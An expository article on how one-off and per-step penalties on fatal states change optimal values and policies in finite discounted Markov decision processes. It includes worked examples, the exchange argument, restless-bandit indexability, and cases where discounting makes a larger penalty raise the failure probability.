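# How penalties on unsafe states change optimal policies in Markov decision processes

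## What does it mean to penalise an unsafe state?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent is in some state and takes an action. The action and chance together determine the next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual way to state a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error.

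Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to work quickly and to stay away from the stairs. A reward for each parcel encourages speed but may not be enough to keep the robot away from the stairs. The simplest remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever the robot falls down them. This subtraction is a penalty on an unsafe state. The robot still maximises its total reward and is not forbidden from entering that state, so whether it avoids the stairs depends on the size of the penalty, the probability of falling, the reward from the risky route and how heavily it discounts future rewards.

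Penalties are popular largely because they leave the rest of the problem unchanged. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, point out that control problems with hard constraints are difficult to solve in general, so practitioners commonly penalise failure instead and choose the size of the penalty heuristically. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, defend this practice, arguing that a separate cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function, so one might as well look for a better reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, agree that a large negative reward will generally keep an optimal policy away from danger, but object that the designer still does not know how probable an accident is. They also consider it inappropriate for the return of a chemical plant, which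 measures its yield, to include the cost of an explosion that could kill people. They prefer a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises return subject to a limit on an expected cumulative cost.

### States, policies and values

A finite MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for that action (its average, if the reward also depends on where the agent lands). The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. For example, the state of a car approaching a crossing has to include its speed as well as its position, because speed affects whether the car can still stop.

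The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and penalties count for less. The agent multiplies each one by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps until it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward or penalty ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value in state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

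V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The companion function Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards, so that Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′. Write V∗(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from s, and Q∗(s, a) for the same thing after a first action a. These satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

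V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

The optimal value of a state is the reward for taking the best action now, plus the discounted average of the optimal values of the states that action may lead to.

In a finite discounted MDP, a policy gains nothing from using the agent's full history or choosing actions at random. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state achieves V∗ from every state. The proof starts from the Markov assumption. Once the agent reaches s′, the best it can still achieve is V∗(s′), whatever happened before, so no policy can achieve more from s than the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Suppose the agent takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in that equation. V∗(s) is then at most the first reward under this policy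 plus γ times the expected V∗ of the next state. Applying the same bound to each later state in turn leaves a term with a factor γᵗ, which tends to zero. The policy therefore achieves at least V∗(s) from every state s.

When one policy is best from every state at once, the agent never has to do worse from one starting point to do better from another. This depends on the agent being able to see its state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that under partial observation there is, in general, no stationary policy that is best from every state.

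There may be several optimal policies. A deterministic policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it takes an action with the highest Q∗. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026) restates and proves this for the finite discounted case. If a safe action and a dangerous one tie for the highest Q∗ in a state that the agent will visit, then one optimal policy is safe and another is not, and the rewards give no reason to prefer either. Theorems about penalties therefore usually concern *every* optimal policy.

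A penalty changes the rewards but not the transitions, so the penalised problem is also a finite discounted MDP, and everything above holds for it whatever the size of the penalty.

### Unsafe, fatal and doomed

An unsafe state is one the designer wants the agent to avoid. Some unsafe states are temporary. For example, a robot that strays into a corridor full of people can drive out again. A fatal state is an unsafe state that the agent can never leave. The theory mostly deals with fatal states, under various names. Geibel and Wysotzki write of "error states", at which control of the process ends, Massiani and colleagues of an absorbing failure set, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues of unsafe absorbing states. Permanence is convenient because failure then happens at most once, at a definite time.

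Some states lead to a safety violation whatever actions the agent takes, even though they are not violations themselves. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call these states irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their example is a car that has not hit the pedestrian in front of it but is too close and too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes immediately. They expect an engineer to be able to list the violations but not the irrecoverable states, because that requires knowing the dynamics (how long the car needs to stop, for instance), which the agent may have to learn.

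Massiani and colleagues make the same distinction by defining the complementary set of states. They call a state viable if some policy avoids failure forever from there, and they call the set of all viable states the viability kernel. An agent in the kernel can stay there indefinitely. Any state outside it is either a failure state or one from which every policy leads to failure in finite time.

Both definitions assume deterministic transitions. When transitions are stochastic, a state is non-viable if every policy starting from it has some probability of failure, even one in a million. "Non-viable" is therefore a better term than "doomed", which is too strong for many states outside the kernel.

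The designer attaches the penalty only to the fatal states. The penalty affects the values of the states that lead to them, because the Bellman equation defines each state's value in terms of the values of its successors.

### Once, at every step, or for ever

The simplest penalty is a single amount p, subtracted from the reward for the move that takes the agent into a fatal state. Because the agent then stays in that state forever, the model needs a way to stop the penalty from repeating. Geibel and Wysotzki add an extra state that the agent moves to after an error, where nothing further happens, and Massiani and colleagues use a similar sink state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues *replace* the reward for entering an unsafe state instead of subtracting from it. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty p = r − R, where r is the old reward and R is the new one.

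If the agent can leave an unsafe state, a penalty of c for every step spent there is often more sensible than a one-off penalty for entering. The total penalty for a stay of k steps, discounted to the moment of arrival, is c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the total is 1 for one step and about 4.1 for five steps, and it never exceeds 10. The per-step penalty gives the agent a reason to leave quickly, whereas after a one-off entry penalty its only reason to leave is whatever the task offers elsewhere.

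Combining the two ideas penalises the agent at every step in a state that it can never leave. Thomas and colleagues make every unsafe state absorbing and give it a reward of −C per step, so the total discounted reward from arrival onwards is −(C + γC + γ²C + …) = −C/(1 − γ). *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a variant for states that an agent cannot undo without human help. After entering one, the agent receives a constant reward of R_min − ε, slightly below the lowest ordinary reward, for a discounted total of (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ).

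Anyone comparing penalties across papers has to convert them to the same form first. A penalty of 5 applied once totals 5. Applied at every step forever, its discounted total is 50 at γ = 0.9 and 500 at γ = 0.99, the value that Thomas and colleagues use in their experiments. In their version, the per-step penalty C starts one step after the move into the unsafe state, so the equivalent one-off penalty at the time of the move is γC/(1 − γ).

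Rewards can also contain a penalty that nobody has labelled as one. Several standard simulated robots, among them a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, earn a constant "alive bonus" for each step on which they have not fallen over. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks so that the task reward would not implicitly encode the safety objective. The algebra bears them out. Suppose the bonus is b per step and the agent makes its fatal move at step T, having collected the bonus on each step before that. The bonuses are worth

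b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · b/(1 − γ)

The first term is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The second is exactly a one-off penalty of b/(1 − γ) on failing. At γ = 0.99 a bonus of 1 per step amounts to a penalty of 100. (This assumes that the bonus continues for as long as the agent survives, including after it has finished the task.)

### Why the value is G − pρ

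From here on p is a one-off charge on entering a fatal state. Follow an agent under some fixed policy. Let T be the step on which it makes the fatal move, counting the first move as step 0, and let T be infinite if it never fails. On any particular run, the discounted sum of penalised rewards is the discounted sum of the ordinary rewards minus pγᵀ, where γᵀ counts as zero if T is infinite. Now average over all runs. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, and p is a constant, so

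V^π(s; p) = G^π(s) − p · ρ^π(s)

Here G is the task return, the expected discounted sum of rewards without the penalty, and ρ is the discounted risk, the expected value of γᵀ. Massiani and colleagues set up their penalised problem in this form for deterministic systems, where ρ is simply γᵀ. Their T is also one larger than ours, so a fatal first move has a discounted risk of γ instead of 1, and a penalty must be 1/γ times as large to have the same effect.

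Neither G nor ρ depends on p, so a fixed policy's value is linear in p, equal to G at p = 0 and falling at rate ρ as p increases. A heavier penalty can change which policy is optimal, but it doesn't change the risk of any given policy.

The identity extends to other cases. If there are several fatal states with penalties of different sizes, pρ becomes a sum with one term for each state. If the agent receives a penalty of c for each step in an unsafe state that it can leave, the expected discounted number of steps spent there replaces ρ.

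The discounted risk ρ^π(s) is the value function of an imaginary task whose only reward is 1 for entering a fatal state, so we can compute it like any other value function. It is the average, over the possible next states s′, of 1 if s′ is fatal and γρ^π(s′) otherwise.

The discounted risk ρ is never larger than the failure probability, which is the undiscounted chance that the agent ever reaches a fatal state. As long as γ is above zero, ρ is zero exactly when the failure probability is zero, but otherwise the two can differ greatly. An agent certain to die on step 40 has a failure probability of 1 but, at γ = 0.9, a discounted risk of 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. An agent with a 2% chance of dying on its first move and no risk afterwards has a higher discounted risk.

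Most people who say they want a safe agent presumably have the probability of failure in mind. Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as this probability and show that it too is an expected sum of costs, provided that the costs have a discount factor of 1. If an agent incurs a cost of 1 when it fails and no other costs, its total cost is either 1 or 0, so the expected total is the probability of failure. The Bellman equation above has a single γ, so it does not cover an objective that subtracts this undiscounted risk from a discounted return. Massiani and colleagues do not need the discount in ρ to define safety, but they keep it so that they can combine risk and return linearly.

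Nangue Tasse and colleagues, by contrast, drop discounting. ρ then equals the failure probability, but the theory only covers tasks in which an optimal policy is sure to reach an absorbing state eventually. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a compromise in which a "safety critic" estimates danger separately, with its own discount factor.

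### An example with three choices

An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 makes one irreversible choice at the start: go direct, take a detour or stay put forever. If it goes direct, it immediately reaches the goal with probability 0.8 or dies with probability 0.2. If it takes the detour, the outcome comes two steps later, but the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Staying gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If the agent dies, it enters a fatal state, where it receives a penalty p on entry and no rewards afterwards.

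The start is a viable state because an agent that stays there never dies. The two states along the detour are not viable, because the agent cannot turn back and faces a 5% chance of death whatever it does. Even so, an agent on the detour is in much less danger than one that takes the direct route from the viable start.

For the direct route, G = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and ρ = 0.2. The detour's outcome comes two steps later, so discounting multiplies both quantities by 0.9² = 0.81, giving G = 0.81 × 0.95 × 10 = 7.695 and ρ = 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0405.

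| Policy | Task return G | Discounted risk ρ | Failure probability | Value under penalty p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 − 0.2p |
| Detour | 7.695 | 0.0405 | 0.05 | 7.695 − 0.0405p |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detour cuts the failure probability to a quarter of that on the direct route, and the discounted risk to about a fifth. The extra reduction comes entirely from the two steps of delay, which don't make failure any less likely. The values in the last column fall linearly with p at different rates, so the best policy changes wherever a different value becomes the highest.

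## How do state values and optimal policies move as the penalty grows?

In the three-choice example, the best policy changes from the direct route to the detour when their values are equal. This happens when 8 − 0.2p = 7.695 − 0.0405p, which gives p = 0.305/0.1595, or about 1.91. The best policy changes from the detour to staying put when 7.695 − 0.0405p = 1, which gives p = 6.695/0.0405, or about 165. The lines for the direct route and staying put cross at p = 35, but the best policy doesn't change there because the detour is worth about 6.28 and the other two are worth only 1.

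| Penalty p | Best choice | Value of the start | Task return G | Discounted risk ρ | Failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to about 1.91 | Direct | 8 − 0.2p | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| about 1.91 to about 165 | Detour | 7.695 − 0.0405p | 7.695 | 0.0405 | 0.05 |
| above about 165 | Stay put | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gives up the direct route at a penalty of less than a fifth of the goal reward, but it still accepts a 5% chance of death until the penalty is more than sixteen times the goal reward. A designer who tried penalties of 5, 50 and 150 would therefore see the same behaviour each time.

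Much of the pattern in this table holds for every finite discounted MDP. A larger penalty never raises the optimal value of any state, and never raises the discounted risk or task return of an optimal policy. However, an action can drop out of the optimal policy as the penalty grows and return at a larger penalty, which does not happen in this example.

### Lower rewards mean lower values in every state

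Optimal values cannot rise when rewards fall. The standard proof uses the Bellman operator T, which turns any list of state values V into a new list TV by replacing V∗ with V on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

This operator is monotone, meaning that raising some entries of V cannot lower any entry of TV, because γ and the probabilities are nonnegative. Let T̃ be the same operator with rewards r̃ that never exceed r. Then, for any V, T̃V does not exceed TV in any entry.

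Value iteration starts with V₀ = 0 in every state and applies the operator over and over. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least γ, so the values converge to the optimal ones. Run it with both sets of rewards and suppose that after n rounds Ṽₙ ≤ Vₙ in every state. Then

Ṽₙ₊₁ = T̃Ṽₙ ≤ T̃Vₙ ≤ TVₙ = Vₙ₊₁

The first inequality holds because T̃ is monotone, and the second because r̃ ≤ r. Both lists start at zero, so by induction the inequality holds after every round, and it also holds in the limit. The result applies when the penalty rises from p₁ to p₂, because this lowers r(s, a) by (p₂ − p₁) times the probability that action a leads directly to a fatal state.

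Massiani and colleagues give a shorter argument for a single penalty. The value of each policy, G − pρ, falls or stays the same as p rises, so the highest of these values does too. The induction is longer, but it still works when the designer lowers different rewards by different amounts. It also shows how a penalty spreads to states that the designer never penalised. After n rounds, Vₙ is the best total that the agent can collect in n steps, so the penalty affects Vₙ only at states from which the agent could die within n steps. On the detour, the first round gives the state just before the outcome a value of 9.5 − 0.05p. The second round gives the state before that 0.9 times as much, or 8.55 − 0.045p. In the third round, the penalty reaches the start, where the detour is worth 7.695 − 0.0405p.

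*Indexability of Finite State Restless Multi-Armed Bandit and Rollout Policy* (Mittal, Meshram and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of induction to study restless bandits, the source of much of the mathematics of penalties. In a restless bandit problem, a decision-maker has many projects, such as machines in need of maintenance, but can activate only a few at a time, and every project keeps changing whether it is active or not. The problem is very hard to solve exactly, so a common approach, introduced by Peter Whittle in 1988, is to put a penalty λ on activation and study one project at a time. Each project is then an MDP with two actions, "rest" and "activate". The penalty λ corresponds to p, and the expected discounted number of activations corresponds to ρ.

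### The value is an upper envelope of straight lines

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. With three actions in each of ten states there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. One of them is always optimal, so

V∗(s; p) = max over π of [ G^π(s) − p · ρ^π(s) ]

For a given state, each policy contributes one straight line to a graph of value against penalty, with intercept G and slope −ρ. The optimal value at each penalty is the highest of these lines, so its graph is their upper envelope. This graph is continuous and consists of finitely many straight pieces. It never rises as the penalty grows, because no line has a positive slope. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2020), in *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm*, prove the corresponding result for a penalty on activation. They minimise costs, so their optimal value is the lower envelope of a set of rising lines.

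The envelope is also convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between two points on the graph never passes below it. Suppose a penalty p lies a fraction w of the way from p₁ to p₂, and let π be optimal at p. The value of π at p is (1 − w) times its value at p₁ plus w times its value at p₂. Neither of those values can exceed the optimal value at the same penalty, so V∗(s; p) ≤ (1 − w)V∗(s; p₁) + wV∗(s; p₂). Each additional unit of penalty therefore lowers the optimal value by no more than the one before.

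If all the policies that are optimal at p have the same discounted risk ρ in state s, the slope of the graph at p is −ρ. Every other policy has a lower value at p, and since there are finitely many policies, a small enough change in p cannot make any of the others optimal. Near p, the graph is therefore the line shared by the policies that are optimal at p. If those policies differ in ρ, the graph has a kink at p. The riskiest of them is optimal just below p, and the least risky is optimal just above it. In the example, the slope changes from −0.2 to −0.0405 at the first kink and to 0 at the second.

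Once the slope of V∗(s; p) in p reaches zero, it stays at zero. If a policy is optimal at p₁ and carries no risk from s, its value from s is its task return G, whatever the penalty. The optimal value of s at any higher penalty p₂ is therefore at least G. It is also at most V∗(s; p₁) = G, because the optimal value never rises with the penalty, so it equals G. This is the stochastic version of a result that Massiani and colleagues prove for deterministic systems, where every viable state keeps a fixed value once the penalty is high enough to make every optimal policy safe. The value of a non-viable state falls without limit as the penalty grows. At p = 1000, the start state in the example still has value 1, but the first state on the detour, which an optimal agent never visits at that penalty, has value 8.55 − 45 = −36.45.

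Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, give an example in which the agent can leave the unsafe state. A shop holds at most three items, and in each period customers want zero, one or two more, with equal probability. The unsafe state is a stock of −1, which means that a customer is waiting and the shop pays a backlog penalty of about $100. With an ordering cost of about $40 and γ = 0.9, the best policy is to restock to three items whenever stock falls below two. A shop that starts with no backlog and follows this policy never has one. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the value of the backlog state by the same amount and leaves the other four values unchanged. The policy remains optimal however high the penalty goes. If the penalty is about 3% lower, a shop with one item left does better not to order, even though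 it then has a one-in-three chance of a backlog.

Convexity also helps find the switching penalties without listing every policy. Solving the three-choice example at p = 0 and p = 200 gives the direct route, with value 8 − 0.2p, and staying put, with a constant value of 1. These two lines cross at p = 35, where solving again gives the detour, with a value of 6.28. If the optimal value there had been 1, convexity would have ruled out any policy better than the first two between 0 and 200. The detour's line crosses the other two at about 1.91 and 165, and solving at those penalties gives nothing higher, so five solutions are enough to draw the complete graph up to p = 200. Beyond that the graph is flat, because staying put carries no risk.

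### Why discounted risk and task return both fall

The central result about behaviour takes only two inequalities. Let π₁ be optimal at penalty p₁ and π₂ at a higher penalty p₂, and write G₁, ρ₁, G₂ and ρ₂ for their task returns and discounted risks from some state s. Since π₁ is optimal at p₁, switching to π₂ there cannot help:

G₁ − p₁ρ₁ ≥ G₂ − p₁ρ₂

Likewise, switching to π₁ cannot help at p₂:

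G₂ − p₂ρ₂ ≥ G₁ − p₂ρ₁

Add the two. The task returns cancel, and what remains rearranges to

(p₂ − p₁)(ρ₁ − ρ₂) ≥ 0

The first factor is positive, so ρ₂ ≤ ρ₁, which means discounted risk cannot rise with the penalty. The first inequality then gives G₁ − G₂ ≥ p₁(ρ₁ − ρ₂) ≥ 0, so the task return cannot rise either. This is an exchange argument, because it evaluates each policy at the penalty for which the other is optimal.

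The proof makes no assumption about how the MDP is built, but it depends on what the agent optimises. It applies to the discounted risk, which is the quantity p multiplies here, but a larger penalty can still increase the failure probability.

The inequalities also show what the agent pays for safety. Together they say that

p₁(ρ₁ − ρ₂) ≤ G₁ − G₂ ≤ p₂(ρ₁ − ρ₂)

so the task return that the agent gives up for each unit of discounted risk lies between the two penalties. In the example, moving from the direct route to the detour costs 0.305 of task return and removes 0.1595 of discounted risk, a price of 1.91 per unit. Moving from the detour to staying put costs 6.695 and removes only 0.0405, at 165 per unit. These prices are the switching penalties. As p rises, the agent makes the cheap reductions in risk first and the expensive ones later, if at all.

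If ρ₁ = ρ₂, then G₁ = G₂, so raising the penalty never lowers task return without also lowering discounted risk. It can lower risk without lowering task return only when p₁ = 0. If two policies tie for the highest task return, any positive penalty rules out the riskier one.

Both inequalities hold for each start state s separately, with that state's own returns and risks, because an optimal policy in a discounted MDP is optimal from all states at once. So the agent never becomes safer from one state by becoming more dangerous from another. This would not follow if π₁ and π₂ were optimal only from one particular start state. Such policies can do anything in states they never reach from that start, so the inequalities could fail in those states.

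It also doesn't matter which optimal policy one picks when there are several. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, point out that papers on restless bandits often refer to "the" optimal policy as shrinking with the penalty, without specifying whether this holds for every optimal policy or at least one. The exchange argument applies to any optimal policy at p₁ and any at p₂, provided that the penalties differ. Two policies that are optimal at the same penalty can have different risks.

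Akbarzadeh and Mahajan make the same two comparisons but use them to bound the change in value. In the notation used here, their result is

(p₂ − p₁)ρ₂ ≤ V∗(s; p₁) − V∗(s; p₂) ≤ (p₂ − p₁)ρ₁

Since ρ is at most 1, raising a one-off penalty by 1 can never lower the value of a state by more than 1.

A small grid world from Geibel and Wysotzki shows the trade-off across many states. The agent moves on a 6 × 6 grid with error states along two edges and two goals worth 1, one of them next to the error states. Each move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. The agent maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the ordinary value and ξ is a weight. When both terms have the same discount factor, this is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ on entering an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki wanted the failure probability to stay below 13% from as many states as possible. With ξ = 4, a penalty of about 0.25,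 the agent simply maximised its return. Its mean value over the possible start states was 0.46, but two of those states exceeded the limit. With ξ = 0, which amounts to an infinite penalty, all of them met the limit and the mean value was 0.442. At ξ = 0.64, a penalty of about 1.6, the agent met the limit everywhere with a policy that lay between the two. (Their main run did not discount risk, so these conversions are approximate. A second run with discounted risk ended in the same intermediate policy.)

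### Why policies jump while values do not

At a switching penalty p, the old and new policies have equal values, so G₁ − G₂ = p(ρ₁ − ρ₂). The loss of task return exactly offsets the reduction in expected penalty, so the optimal value changes slope but does not jump. The agent's behaviour does change abruptly. In the example, its failure probability drops from 20% to 5% as p passes 1.91. No penalty produces a deterministic policy with a failure probability of 10%, because the example contains no such policy.

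A policy can therefore be very close to optimal and still be far more dangerous than the optimal policy. At p = 2, the detour is worth 7.614 and the direct route 7.6, but the direct route is four times as likely to kill the agent. An approximate planning method that got within 0.2% of the best value could choose either.

*Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) reports a jump of this kind in a model of when to move hospital patients into intensive care before an emergency forces it. The policies differ in the threshold at which they transfer a patient. Raising one reward from 240 to 260 moves the threshold of the best robust policy from 8 to 4. A robust policy here is one that performs best under the least favourable transition probabilities in a given set, and these probabilities may change along with the reward. In the simulations, the hospital's performance under any one threshold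 is stable, and most of the change comes from the switch to a different policy.

It is therefore useful to know how far a given policy is from the next switch. Tan and Hartman derive the exact range of a reward parameter over which a policy stays optimal. Adapted to a penalty, their method goes as follows. For each state s and each alternative action a, suppose that the agent takes a once and then returns to its policy π. Let c be the task return that it loses by doing so and d the discounted risk that it avoids (either may be negative). The policy π is optimal exactly when

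c ≥ p · d for every s and a

This is the Bellman condition that no single deviation has a higher Q-value than the policy. The inequality requires p to be at most c/d when d is positive and at least c/d when d is negative. The policy is optimal for every p between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. For the detour, comparison with going direct gives c = −0.305 and d = −0.1595, so the lower limit is 1.91. Comparison with staying put gives c = 6.695 and d = 0.0405, so the upper limit is 165. With ten states and three actions, this method compares a policy with 20 deviations instead of all 59,048 other policies.

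A policy can be much more sensitive to a change in one direction than in the other. In the shop example, the ordering cost could fall by 46% before the best policy changed, but it could rise by only 4%. When the estimates of both the ordering cost and the backlog penalty may be wrong, Tan and Hartman can guarantee that the policy remains optimal only if neither is off by more than 2%.

Similar methods exist for more complicated changes to the rewards. *An Inverse Method for Policy-Iteration Based Algorithms* (2009) lets costs depend on several parameters and computes conditions under which a reference policy stays optimal. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) does this for arbitrary changes to the reward function. An MDP can also be written as a linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Research on how such problems respond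 to a changing parameter dates from the 1950s. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) takes this approach to a problem that trades average reward against its variance, and again finds finitely many critical points, with an optimal policy that stays the same on each interval between them.

This simplicity depends on the parameter being in the rewards. When transition probabilities vary instead, each region of the parameter space still has its own optimal policy, but the value within a region can involve polynomials of very high degree, according to *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026). *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) shows that, in a model of a patient who is healthy, sick or dead, with fixed rewards, the set of transition probabilities that keeps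 the total reward within a given bound is not convex. A designer who changes how likely an accident is, for instance by adding a guard rail, therefore cannot rely on the straight lines that describe a change in the penalty.

### An abandoned action can come back

Once a complete policy stops being optimal as the penalty grows, it never becomes optimal again. Suppose that π is optimal at two penalties. Each policy's value is a straight-line function of the penalty, so the difference between π's value and any other policy's value is also a straight line. This difference is at least zero at both penalties, so it is at least zero everywhere between them. The penalties at which π is optimal therefore form a single interval.

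The same is not true of an action, because many policies can share it. Consider an agent with two actions at the start and no discounting, which is harmless here because the task ends after at most two steps. Action b ends the task with an expected reward of 8 and a 0.1 chance of death. Action a leads to a second state, where the agent chooses between a gamble with an expected reward of 10 and a 0.5 chance of death and a safe exit with a reward of 1. This gives three possible plans:

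| Plan | Value under penalty p | Best when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, then gamble | 10 − 0.5p | p is below 5 |
| b | 8 − 0.1p | p is between 5 and 70 |
| a, then exit | 1 | p is above 70 |

When the penalty is below 5, the agent takes a, because a leads to the largest reward. Between 5 and 70, it prefers b. Above 70, the expected penalty from b's 0.1 chance of death outweighs its extra task return, so the agent takes a again, this time to reach the safe exit. Risk falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0 and task return from 10 to 8 to 1, as they must by the exchange argument, even though the first action switches from a to b and back to a.

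The cause is a change in what the agent would do after taking a. In the second state, the exit becomes better than the gamble at p = 18. Up to that point, Q∗(start, a) falls by 0.5 for each unit of penalty and Q∗(start, b) falls by only 0.1, so b gains on a. Beyond 18, a is worth a constant 1 while b continues to lose value. The lead of b therefore peaks at 5.2 when p = 18 and shrinks to zero at p = 70. The change cannot be seen in the agent's behaviour, because an optimal agent never enters the second state when p is between 5 and 70.

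An observer who sees only the first move could easily misjudge the policy's risk. The agent takes a at both p = 3 and p = 100, but its chance of death is 50% at p = 3 and zero at p = 100. A designer who saw the agent stop choosing a when the penalty rose, and blocked a as dangerous, would remove the only safe route.

This question is central to research on restless bandits. Whittle's method requires a project to be "indexable", roughly meaning that once the price of activation is high enough to make resting optimal in some state, resting stays optimal there at every higher price. *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) expresses this condition using a critical price for each state, below which activating is the only optimal action and above which resting is.

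Not every project is indexable. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) constructs one with two states, A and B, whose optimal actions both reverse when a penalty is added. Without a penalty, the agent should activate in A and rest in B. With a penalty of α per activation, it should rest in A and activate in B, so penalizing activation has made it optimal in B. Without the penalty, resting in B is optimal because it leads to A, from which the agent can reach a state that gives a reward of α for every activation, indefinitely. The penalty cancels that reward completely, so an agent in B does better to activate at once and pursue a separate, one-off reward.

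Mittal and colleagues find another case numerically, in a project with five states and a discount factor of 0.9. They give the agent a subsidy for resting, which has the same effect as a charge for activating, and compute the optimal action in every state for a range of subsidies. In the third state, the optimal action does not move steadily from activating to resting as the subsidy rises. The reward for resting tends to be higher in the higher-numbered states, while the reward for activating tends to be lower. They observe that projects in which both rewards move in the same direction are indexable, and that most of the applications they have in mind, such as scheduling in communication systems, are of this kind.

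When the model is known, the algorithm of Gast and colleagues can test a project with 1,000 states for indexability in under a second, and one with 15,000 states in under ten minutes. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan give conditions that guarantee indexability, such as a discount factor below 0.5, which makes the immediate charge for activation outweigh any later effects of activation.

That guarantee does not extend to penalties on fatal states, because an action may incur no penalty when the agent takes it. Suppose that in the two-step example, γ = 0.4 and b gives a reward of 3 with a 0.04 chance of death, so b is worth 3 − 0.04p. After one step of discounting, a is worth 4 − 0.2p if the agent then takes the gamble and 0.4 if it takes the exit. The agent therefore chooses a and the gamble up to p = 6.25, b from there to 65, and a again at higher penalties, this time followed by the exit.

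## When does a larger penalty leave the danger unchanged or make it worse?

By the exchange argument, a larger penalty on entering fatal states never raises the discounted risk of an optimal policy. But a designer usually wants to reduce something else, such as the chance of failure or the number of accidents of every kind, and these can rise while the discounted risk falls. A designer can also create a penalty that the agent gets back in full.

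### Discounting rewards delay

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has two options. Option A earns a reward of 1 and kills the agent immediately with probability 0.5. Option B earns nothing and kills the agent for certain after ten steps.

| Option | Task return G | Discounted risk ρ | Failure probability | Value under penalty p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5p |
| B | 0 | 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349 | 1 | −0.349p |

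The two values are equal at p = 1/0.151, or about 6.6. Above that, the agent chooses certain death over a 50% chance of it. No larger penalty reverses this, because B's advantage over A grows with p. At p = 1000, A is worth −499 and B about −349. Switching from A to B lowers the discounted risk from 0.5 to 0.349, as the exchange argument requires, but it doubles the probability of failure, which the monotonicity result does not cover.

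The agent prefers B because discounting treats risk as if some outside event ended the episode with probability 1 − γ after each step. The discounted risk is then the probability that the agent fails before the episode ends. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) similarly interprets a discounted measure of safety as the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves an equivalent result about limits on risk. Keeping the discounted risk below δ is the same as keeping the average probability that the agent is still safe after h steps above 1 − δ, where the average is over all h with weights (1 − γ)γʰ. For option A this average is 0.5, because an agent that survives the first move is never in danger again. For option B it is about 0.65, because the agent is certain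 to be safe for small h, where the weights are largest.

An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore treats B as if there were a 65% chance of the episode ending before B kills it. That is reasonable if episodes do end at random, with a 10% chance at each step. More often, people set γ below 1 to make the problem easier to solve, and then the agent's preference for B is an artefact of that choice.

The reversal can occur only if every option carries some risk. If the agent could also do nothing, for no reward and no risk, doing nothing would beat B at every positive penalty. Discounting can rank two risky policies in the wrong order, but it can't make a safe policy look risky. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that when the goal is to reach a safe region, discounting favours early arrival but doesn't change which policies have any chance of arriving.

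Raising γ above about 0.933 fixes this example, because γ¹⁰ then exceeds one half and the agent prefers A at every penalty. But at γ = 0.99 the problem returns if B takes 69 steps to kill the agent, and for any γ below 1 some delay is long enough to cause it. In a given finite MDP, a γ close enough to 1 ranks policies by failure probability wherever those probabilities differ, but how close it has to be depends on the delays.

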